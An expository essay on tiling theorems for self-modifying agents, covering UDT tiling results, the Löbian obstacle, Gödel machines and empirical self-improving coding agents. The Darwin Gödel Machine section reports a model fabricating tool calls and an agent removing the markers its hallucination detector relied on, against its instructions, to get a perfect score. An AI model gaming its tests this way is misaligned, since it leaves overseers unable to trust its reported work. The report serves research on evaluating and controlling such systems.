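In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched what they believed were the first published tiling theorems for UDT. Armstrong had argued that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic beliefs, but he hadn't shown that any probabilistic agent tiles. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about expected utility seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

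In this model, a *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, including its memories. Some actions are *self-modifying*, meaning they force the policy to assign particular actions to particular observations. Every self-modifying action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

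We can turn any policy into one that behaves the same way without self-modification. Suppose a robot would normally turn right on Tuesday, but on Monday it solders in a change that makes it turn left. Under the equivalent policy, the robot only pretends to solder on Monday, then chooses to turn left on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues call this equivalent policy the *effective policy*. They assume that one always exists, which rules out actions that allow endless loops of rewrites or rewrites whose result depends on the order in which they take effect.

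Their first theorem needs only *policy fairness*, the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, an environment can penalise agents for walking east, because they can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ or for the way they think. No tiling theorem can hold in every environment, so some condition like this is necessary.

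The theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility. Given policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the effective version of that policy is just as good. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes a single decision that covers every situation, so it has no later decision to trust. They also objected that nobody could build a powerful agent this way, since a realistic agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises.

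### Two presses of a button

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses one action at a time. Given its present observation, it takes the action with the highest expected utility under its prior, while uncertain about what it does in other situations. This uncertainty makes it meaningful to ask whether the agent trusts its own choices, but it also creates coordination problems among them.

In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks it to press again. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and a mismatch pays nothing. The agent knows these rules throughout.

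Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent gives its other self a 20 per cent chance of pressing green, whatever it presses itself. Green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. It would press green only if it thought its other self had more than a one-in-three chance of pressing green. If the agent could press green and rewrite itself to press green the other time, it would get $10 for certain. It therefore has a good reason to rewrite itself, even though the game is fair.

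A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases, and the second theorem does so by assuming *policy coordination*. This means that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent judges each of that policy's actions at least as good as the action it actually takes. In the button game, pressing green twice is the better policy, but the agent values a single green press at $2 and a red one at $4, so the assumption fails.

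UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if policy fairness and policy coordination hold. Fairness makes the effective version of its policy, which contains no self-modifying actions, as good as the policy itself. Coordination then implies that the agent judges each action in the effective version to be at least as good as its actual one. The proof does not depend on how the agent makes its decisions, and Demski and colleagues criticise their own theorem because the agent's trust comes almost entirely from the assumption that it believes those decisions are good.

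### Relying on a choice without knowing it

The third theorem assumes less about the quality of the agent's decisions and more about its knowledge of how it makes them. Let o be the present observation and o′ the observation at which a rewrite would take effect. We write V(a) for the expected utility under the prior if the agent does a at o, and V(a, b) for the expected utility under the prior if it also does b at o′.

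The agent can also consider its response at o′ under a description, without knowing which action fits it. Two descriptions matter.

- J is "whichever response belongs to the best pair", where a pair consists of an ordinary action at o and any response at o′.
- K is "whichever response at o′ has the highest expected utility when considered on its own".

V(a, J) is then the agent's estimate if it does a now and does whatever J turns out to be at o′. The theorem has five assumptions.

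- *Limited self-modification.* A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself self-modifying.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then choosing it anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.) For the best ordinary action a, V(a, J) is at least as high as the value of the best pair. The agent loses nothing by knowing its response only as J.
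- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that J and K are the same response.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will do K at o′, because that is how UDT 1.0 chooses. It need not know which action K is.

Let m be any self-modifying action at o, m′ its ordinary counterpart, and b₀ the response that m forces at o′. Below, "best" means best over all ordinary actions a at o.

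1. V(m) = V(m′, b₀), by fine-grained fairness.
2. V(m′, b₀) is at most the best V(a, b₀), because m′ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. The best V(a, b₀) is at most the value of the best pair, because b₀ is one of the possible responses.
4. The value of the best pair is at most the best V(a, J), by faith in joint argmax.
5. The best V(a, J) equals the best V(a, K), by action coordination.
6. The best V(a, K) equals the best V(a), by knowledge of decision procedure. The agent already expects to do K, so assuming that it does K adds nothing.

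Hence V(m) is at most the best V(a), and the agent does not strictly prefer to rewrite itself. It may still be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't rule out an indifferent agent choosing the rewrite.

In the button game, the proof fails at step 5. The best pair is two green presses, so J is green. But if the agent's prior assigns only a 20 per cent chance to the first press being green, red looks better when the second press is chosen on its own, so K is red.

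Judging from the proof, the last two steps also need every ordinary action to have positive probability, because an agent that is certain of a fact is guaranteed to stay certain given a further condition only if that condition has positive probability. This requirement brings back Diffractor's difficulty with actions that the agent never takes.

An appendix to *Understanding Trust* gives a variant with a stricter coordination assumption, under which the agent's view of the best action for one observation never changes when it learns how it responds to another. This leads to a stronger conclusion, that the agent values no rewrite more highly than pretending to carry it out. But the assumption excludes any game in which the agent's best response to one observation depends on how it responds to others, and Demski and colleagues prefer the main version.

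### Knowing a move's value before finding the move

The agent in the third theorem knows that its response at o′ will be K, but not what K is, so the theorem formally satisfies the Vingean principle. But Demski and colleagues say that faith in joint argmax almost violates it. The agent must value its future choice at least as highly as if it knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

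To see how demanding this is, suppose the agent has settled on an action at o and has two possible responses at o′, one with an expected utility of 0.9 and the other 0.4. The agent is only 70 per cent sure that its calculation will favour the better response. It therefore values leaving the choice open at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. A rewrite that forces the better response is worth 0.9, so the agent prefers to rewrite itself. The game is fair, and the agent would in fact choose the better response without the rewrite. It wants the rewrite only because it can't yet tell how its calculation will come out.

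Demski and colleagues mention two further weaknesses. Their expressions put one expectation inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. Christiano's reflection principle might make this consistent, but no program can compute probabilities that satisfy it. They also call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They expect to weaken these limits considerably but not to remove them for agents that learn. If a rewrite permanently changes the agent's responses, the agent will never finish observing the consequences, so it cannot fully learn whether the rewrite was a good idea.

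### Updatelessness for an agent that has to think

A more realistic theorem would replace the ideal prior with the beliefs of a logical inductor, but UDT would then rely on beliefs that are likely to be terrible, because a logical inductor can start with almost any prices and a UDT agent would keep judging its actions by those early prices. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* similarly complains that UDT in general does not learn, in some senses.

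Demski and colleagues suggest that the agent should act as if it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a variation on counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the predictor lets the agent watch some trial flips before the real one.

- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after *these* trial flips, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the probability of heads. It pays if that probability is below 10/11, which is where an expected loss of $10 on heads balances an expected gain of $100 on tails.
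- If the predictor instead pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the $10, averaged over all the trial flips it might have seen, UDT 1.1 always pays. Suppose that a particular series of trial flips has a prior probability q. Paying after that series adds 0.5 × q × $100 to the agent's prospects, and costs at most q × $10.

The trial flips matter in the first version but not the second, because the predictor takes them into account only in the first. More generally, we can divide the agent's expected utility into branches, one for each possible observation. A UDT agent will act on what it has observed if its choice in one branch has a negligible effect on how likely the branches are and how well the other branches turn out.

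An agent that learns by thinking can change its beliefs without taking in new data, so it isn't obvious what counts as an observation. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, and a policy assigns an action to every possible belief state. But on any given day, a logical inductor sets prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced, so the inductor has no considered estimate of how likely a belief state is.

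Eisenstat proposed Bayesian logical induction to supply these missing probabilities. It separates the "small" sentences, which the inductor's traders bet on, from the "large" ones, which include all sentences about whole price lists. The reasoner is still a logical inductor if the prices of large sentences are changed, so Eisenstat could choose those prices to meet two conditions.

- *Deference.* If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, it gives every sentence the price that Q gives it.
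- *Balance.* Today's price for a sentence equals its expected price tomorrow, exactly and not just in the limit.

For example, let φ have a price of 0.6 today, and suppose that only two price lists are possible tomorrow. One gives φ a price of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The balance condition requires the agent to give each list a probability of one half. When tomorrow comes, the agent learns which list is the true one, and its beliefs change exactly as ordinary probability theory requires. UDT then has observations to work with. (To keep the number of possible lists finite, Eisenstat rounds the prices, more finely each day.)

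The conditions still allow an absurd solution, in which the agent is always certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Balance then holds trivially, but the agent gives probability zero to any change in price, even though its small beliefs may well predict one. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the construction as incomplete.

UDT also needs to estimate what would happen if it took a given action in a given belief state, and sentences about this are large too. The inductor's knowledge about the effects of actions has to carry over from its beliefs about small sentences to these large ones. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two extra rules would help. The first is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. The second is that an agent that believes "for every x, φ(x)" should believe each instance φ(c) to the same extent,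 even if that instance is large. They expect some version of these rules to make a tiling theorem possible for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one.

### Letting the errors average out

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note from 2026, instead allows the troublesome assumption to fail by a shrinking amount. The note names no author but is probably by Eduard Kapelko. It appears on the website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who lists a paper on cyclic ablation that seems to be Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

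*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* begins with the observation that the proof of the third theorem uses faith in joint argmax only once, at step 4, and that both later steps are equalities. So if the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, it prefers a rewrite by at most ε. In the example with values 0.9 and 0.75, ε is 0.15. The remaining task is to show that an agent can learn to reduce this error.

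For this, the note uses a model of learning from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023). The agent faces a series of decisions, and in each one it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive. It also considers a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two requirements.

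- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must have followed the hypothesis often enough that the rewards have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that on round t the agent can take either a known sum x_t between 0 and 1 or the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which it has no time to calculate. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises x_t. It always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually reach x_t. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than by guessing, these hypotheses also keep their promises on average.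 The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the higher of 0.5 and x_t. Since the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn that much, which requires almost always taking the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and the sum when x_t is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses on each round. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so those that keep promising too much run out of money. Small regular allowances let every hypothesis bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. The resulting agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers.

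The model uses only the rewards that the agent actually receives, which avoids some paradoxes of self-reference. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then want to make the other one. The bounded agent learns that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it settles on the first.

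The note applies this model to the pairs of actions in the tiling proof. Each pair consists of an ordinary action at o and a response at o′, and has a fixed average reward. For every pair, some hypotheses recommend it and predict slightly less than this reward. On average the pair earns at least what they predict, so the agent's average shortfall from the best pair's reward must tend to zero.

An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. If it made an error of size 1 on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its average error over the first million rounds would be only 0.00002. The agent in this part of the argument also selects both members of a pair together, which is closer to UDT 1.1 than to UDT 1.0 and avoids some of the difficulty of relying on a choice it has not yet made.

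The note relaxes action coordination and knowledge of decision procedure in the same way, so the agent no longer has to be certain of them. Its preference for a rewrite is at most ε plus a term for each assumption, which depends on how likely the agent thinks that assumption is to fail. These terms also average out if the agent can learn the true rewards and its beliefs about which actions are better are roughly calibrated.

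### What the 2026 note still assumes

Each rewrite in the note still changes only one response, and fairness must still hold. The note then gives three ways to complete the proof.

The main one assumes *branch independence*, which means the agent's action at o is no evidence about its response at o′. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the response, and action B 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if choosing A is a sign that the agent will give the worse response, and choosing B is a sign that it will give the better one, then A looks worth only 0.2 and B 0.8. Branch independence rules this out. The proof also requires one ordinary action to be best at o whatever the response at o′.

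The theorem also assumes that the action with the highest true value at o is an ordinary one. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it implies that no rewrite is truly better than the best ordinary action. The theorem adds only that the agent's estimates will come to agree with this.

An alternative proof replaces branch independence with the requirement that the action the agent actually takes at o would be best however it responded at o′. The best policy might not meet this requirement, so the agent may miss the best outcome overall. This proof also keeps the assumption that an ordinary action is truly best. Neither proof covers the button game, where pressing green is better only if the other press is also green.

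The remaining option is for the agent to commit to exploring, by trying every pair of actions infinitely often but in a shrinking fraction of rounds. In a repeated button game, it would eventually try green twice and discover that this pays $10. The proof then needs neither branch independence nor an action that is always best. The agent also doesn't have to carry out irreversible rewrites to learn their value, because fairness makes each one worth the same as a pair of ordinary actions.

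Diffractor's proof failed when the agent explored, because it needed the agent to take its best action on every turn. This theorem still holds because it is about averages, and the exploratory rounds become too rare to affect them. But the agent has to face the same decision many times, with rewards whose averages stay the same, so the method does not work for an agent that has only one decision to make, as the note acknowledges.

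In *Understanding Trust*, self-modifying actions are a separate class with known effects, and they always work. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026).

In all the theorems for UDT, the predecessor judges its successor's choices by a single set of beliefs. A successor with its own logical inductor would have its own prices, and the 2026 note leaves open how the predecessor should evaluate them. Demski is now working on a related problem without updatelessness. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other progress in AI. He wants to know when one should trust the other.

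## Do these problems arise for the AI agents people build?

The tiling theorems of 2025 and 2026 describe idealised agents, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff never presented their 2013 model as a realistic one. Researchers have argued since 2013 about whether the Löbian obstacle matters for AI systems that people build. They disagree mainly about how useful a proof is to a system that is uncertain about almost everything else.

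### What a proof can establish

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach and doubts the basic design of the 2013 agent, which proves a safety statement for each action. He would rather prove safety properties of the whole system and prove that those properties tile.

Payor is less willing to replace logic with probability. In the discussion of *Working through a small tiling result*, a commenter proposed that an agent accept a successor if it can prove that the successor is very probably safe, with a smaller permitted risk in each generation. Payor replied that whatever works with probabilities can probably be made to work in logic too, although some of what that requires is still missing. Payor also asked why anyone should trust the probabilities on questions of safety. Logical inductors are the best candidate Payor knows of for supplying trustworthy probabilities, but their guarantees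 hold only in the limit.

Hibbard (2015) pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that proofs about the world have a similar weakness. To prove that an action will keep people safe, an agent needs premises about its surroundings. It has to assume prior probabilities for different possible worlds to predict future observations from past ones, and it has to assume that its memory is intact. Its conclusion is no more reliable than these assumptions, so Hibbard recommends estimating the probability of failure and reducing it.

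Hibbard also argues that agents can avoid the obstacle because the universe is finite. Using an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, he puts the number of possible states of the universe over the next trillion years at no more than 2^(10^124). In a theory about a finite domain, every statement can be settled by checking all the cases, so Gödel's theorems don't apply, and Hibbard thinks an agent needs nothing stronger to reason about its successor. This resembles the finite check used to prove in T that all proofs up to a fixed length can be trusted, and like that check, it is too large for any agent to carry out. Hibbard acknowledges that a real agent would have to look for shorter proofs and might not find them.

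Benja Fallenstein defended the use of proofs in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. Fallenstein agreed that a practical AI would rely on probabilities and would never prove that its actions have good outcomes, but said that its proofs would be about its own code. One can prove that a program has some property on an ideal computer, then use error correction and probabilistic reasoning to make it very likely that the program has the same property on a physical one.

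This answers part of Hibbard's objection, since a theorem about code on an ideal computer doesn't depend on which world the agent is in. Such a theorem can establish that the program never changes its goal, but not that the program won't harm anyone, because that is a claim about the world rather than about code.

### Small risks over many changes

Fallenstein wanted proofs mainly because an AI that improves itself might go through billions of rewrites. If each rewrite has a 0.1 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand rewrites is 63 per cent. For a billion rewrites to have a 99 per cent chance of all going well, the risk of each has to be about one in 100 billion.

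The risks can differ between changes. If the first change has a risk of 0.5 per cent and each later change has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 1 per cent however many changes there are. But halving soon becomes stricter than equal shares. The 30th change is allowed a risk of only about 10^−11, and the hundredth less than 10^−32. If the risks shrink more slowly, the strictest limits come later, but the risks of a billion changes that add up to 1 per cent still average 10^−11.

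Testing can't establish such a low risk directly. If a program passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 10^−11 would take about 300 billion trials for every change. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter. Fallenstein was thinking of an early rewrite whose effects show only after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, a situation nobody can simulate beforehand. Fallenstein argued that a formally verified proof is the only known way to be confident enough about such a case.

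Muehlhauser asked about someone who feels that, with enough care, they could make many changes to their own mind and still keep their goals. Fallenstein thought this person was probably underestimating the problem. People change their opinions but don't redesign their brains. A self-improving AI would probably change itself far more than evolution has changed our ancestors' brains in five million years. A person who did manage a long series of such changes would probably do it by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

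The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to a system that makes a huge number of changes, each of which could do lasting harm that nobody notices in time. A system that makes a hundred changes in its lifetime can keep the total risk to 1 per cent if each change carries a risk of one in 10,000. If developers can detect a bad change and undo it, its risk doesn't add to the total in the same way.

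### When predecessor and successor share a flaw

The 63 per cent figure assumes that each change succeeds or fails independently. Successive versions of an agent share much of their code, so their errors probably aren't independent.

Shared errors can make a long series of changes safer. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the agent's method of checking has a flaw that ruins every change, and that otherwise every change is safe. The risk is then 0.1 per cent for each change and for the whole series, whether it has a thousand changes or a billion. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested a similar idea. According to MIRI's interview, he would have used a martingale, a kind of random process, in which the failures are correlated. The chance of any failure can then stay small over a very long time, even if every step is partly random.

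Fallenstein agreed that this was more flexible than a fixed limit per step, but replied that most steps would still require extremely high confidence. That is true of the *new* risk a change adds if all the earlier changes went well. In the example, the first change carries the whole 0.1 per cent risk. If it succeeds, the checking method is sound and later changes add no risk.

A proof-based agent's proofs in a theory T all depend on the assumptions that T is sound and that the safety condition is the right one. If both are true, a billion proofs add no logical risk beyond that of the first, but if either is false, any of the proofs may be worthless. The agent therefore has a few shared risks instead of a billion separate ones, and people can examine them before it starts.

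However, repeated checks are less useful when the checkers share flaws. Suppose an agent and its successor each miss one dangerous change in a thousand. Both would miss the same change one time in a million if their errors were independent, but one time in a thousand if the successor inherited its predecessor's blind spot. In the second case, multiplying the two rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand. A long run of successes is also weak evidence against a flaw that appears only when conditions change.

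### A machine that waits for a proof

Ten years before the Löbian obstacle had a name, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful (*Gödel Machines*, 2003). The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code and its utility function. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's survey of the history of AI, the axioms also cover whatever is known about the environment, including probabilities.

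One part of the program interacts with the world by some ordinary method. Another part searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher expected utility than continuing the search. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. Schmidhuber calls each switch globally optimal because the proof covers the option of waiting for a better program. The switch is optimal according to the axioms, so this doesn't resolve Hibbard's point about assumed probabilities.

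Applying the 2013 argument to the Gödel machine shows that it can run into the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the only effect of a rewrite is to make the machine's proof search faster. The new version would find later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are useful. The machine can establish only that the new version will have proved them useful. To infer that they are useful, it needs the soundness schema for its own axioms. Rewrites that remove the proof searcher, which Schmidhuber explicitly allows, avoid this difficulty because there are no later proofs to trust.

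### A machine that runs tests

For large AI systems, the more immediate difficulty is that nobody can prove whether a given change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which may help or may confuse the language model using it. The system in the paper therefore judges changes by benchmark scores instead of proofs.

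It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model never changes, and the agents modify only the code around it, which includes the tools, the instructions to the model and the order of the work.

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent without a perfect score has some chance.
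2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's benchmark attempts and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks, up to 200 on one of the benchmarks for the most promising agents.
5. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

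After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects; the first agent had solved 20 per cent. On the full version of Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one.

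Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores in the table are for the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
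| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third comparison, which is the closest to the 2013 model where each successor replaces its predecessor, made almost no progress. The full system did well even though only 51 per cent of its new agents could still edit code, because these failures were easy to detect and the parent was still in the archive. If the risk had accumulated with each generation, a 49 per cent failure rate would have been hopeless. Even the best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

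Some of the gains carried over to new conditions. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. But the best Polyglot agent gained only about one percentage point over the first agent when Zhang and colleagues switched it to either of two other models. It had scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, whereas the first agent did equally well on both. Part of its apparent improvement was probably luck or a good fit to those 50 tasks.

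In one experiment, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result without running anything, and the tests did not detect this. Zhang and colleagues ran the search again to fix the problem, this time with a detector. The agent's code added special markers to genuine tool calls, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had made up a call. One agent earned a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, against its instructions. The model could still make up results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. These agents couldn't see the detector's code, and cheating was more common when agents could see it.

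The shared flaw here was in the test. The same detector scores every generation, so once an agent disables it, descendants that keep the change also score highly. People discovered the trick by reading the code.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems that build on the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-agent modifies its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot change the program that chooses parents and maintains the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the later system Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, as the earlier Gödel Agent did.

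### Keeping a budget for mistakes

A benchmark score can go up by chance, so a system that accepts every higher score will accept some changes that make it worse. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) measured how often this happens when agents based on two language models modify themselves, using three benchmarks. When the rule was to accept any higher score, an average of 45.59 per cent of the accepted changes in fact left the agent no better or made it worse. With a statistical test, the figure was 2.78 per cent.

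The test works like a bet that the new version is better. The bet starts with one dollar, and the amount grows or shrinks after each task depending on whether the new version did better than the old one. If the new version is no better, the expected amount never rises above one dollar, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 per cent. A system that accepts a change only when the amount reaches $100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of accepting a change that is no better.

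*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divides an error budget across a series of changes. With a total budget of 5 per cent, the kth test may have an error rate of 5 per cent divided by k(k + 1), which is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and so on. These rates never add up to more than 5 per cent, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5 per cent. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that came before. In a simulation with 40 rounds per run, a rule that relied on a quick screening accepted at least one such change in 76.5 per cent of runs.

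High confidence requires surprisingly few comparisons here. Suppose a change raises the average score by five percentage points. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give, about 13,800 comparisons are enough to detect this nine times out of ten with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 34,300 are enough with an error rate of 10^−11. This is far fewer than 300 billion trials because the test shows only that the new version is better on average. The new version could still cause a disaster once in a million tasks.

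The guarantees also depend on what people measure and what they protect. Gao and colleagues reuse one pool of tasks, which favours changes that happen to suit those tasks, and their guarantee assumes a limit on this bias. Wu and colleagues don't let the system modify the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of the error budget. Changing any of these parts requires a separate argument that the new version is valid. A system that had to find this argument itself, in the same theory as the new verifier, would face the question A1 faced about A0.

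### Proofs that AI systems write

Fallenstein expected future AIs to prove theorems about all of their own components. Muehlhauser was surprised, because formal verification scales badly and people spend a lot of time specifying exactly what a program should do. Fallenstein replied that an AI would not tire of long chains of boring lemmas, and that designers could build it to think about code in a form that translates easily into proofs. For an image-processing routine, the AI might prove only that the routine always finishes within a certain number of steps.

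The part of the prediction about boring lemmas has come true. Agents built on Claude models wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean proof that two FairBots cooperate. The proof is about programs that search for proofs, not about the Claude models or Lean. The researchers still designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, which is the work Muehlhauser worried about.

Lean might be used to prove that the code of its proof checker follows Lean's rules, which is an ordinary statement about software. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove that its rules never lead to a contradiction. For a language model, the difficulty arises before any attempt at proof, because no one has stated exactly what it would mean for all of its reasoning to be correct.

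AI-written proofs can be useful without any such theorem. An AI could propose changes to software and write a proof for each one, which Lean would check, much as StepBot accepts successors. People would have to trust the checker and the statement being proved, and both could stay the same while the AI changed.

### An obstacle that an agent may never notice

An agent faces the Löbian obstacle if it can approve a successor only by assuming that everything the successor proves in their shared theory is true. A1 faces it, and so does a Gödel machine that considers a faster proof search. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do not, because they prove nothing about their successors, and a fixed program selects which successors to keep.

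If an agent acts only on proofs, its search for a proof would fail and it would not make the rewrite. A language model that has to decide whether to adopt a new version of itself might write that the new version reasons as it does and is therefore reliable. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the model doesn't have to derive what it writes from axioms. But its approval would depend on the premise that its own reasoning is reliable, which nobody has justified. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant say that agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but unsound. The obstacle is harder to see in such an agent than in A1, and possibly more dangerous.

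The developers' own argument that a system is safe may also depend on the missing premise. They might argue that the first version approves only safe versions, so the second version is safe and also approves only safe versions, and so on. This assumes that whatever a later version accepts as safe really is safe. People aren't confined to the agent's theory and may have good reasons to believe this, such as a proof checker that no version can alter. But they need to give those reasons, and can't just point out that the agent has no trouble approving its successors.

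The safety measures for the Darwin Gödel Machine don't depend on the agents' judgments about their successors. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, restricted them to programming tasks, and kept a record of every change for people to review. These measures become harder to rely on as agents gain control over the process that tests and selects them. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a design in which one part of the system cannot be modified and can evaluate and halt the rest.
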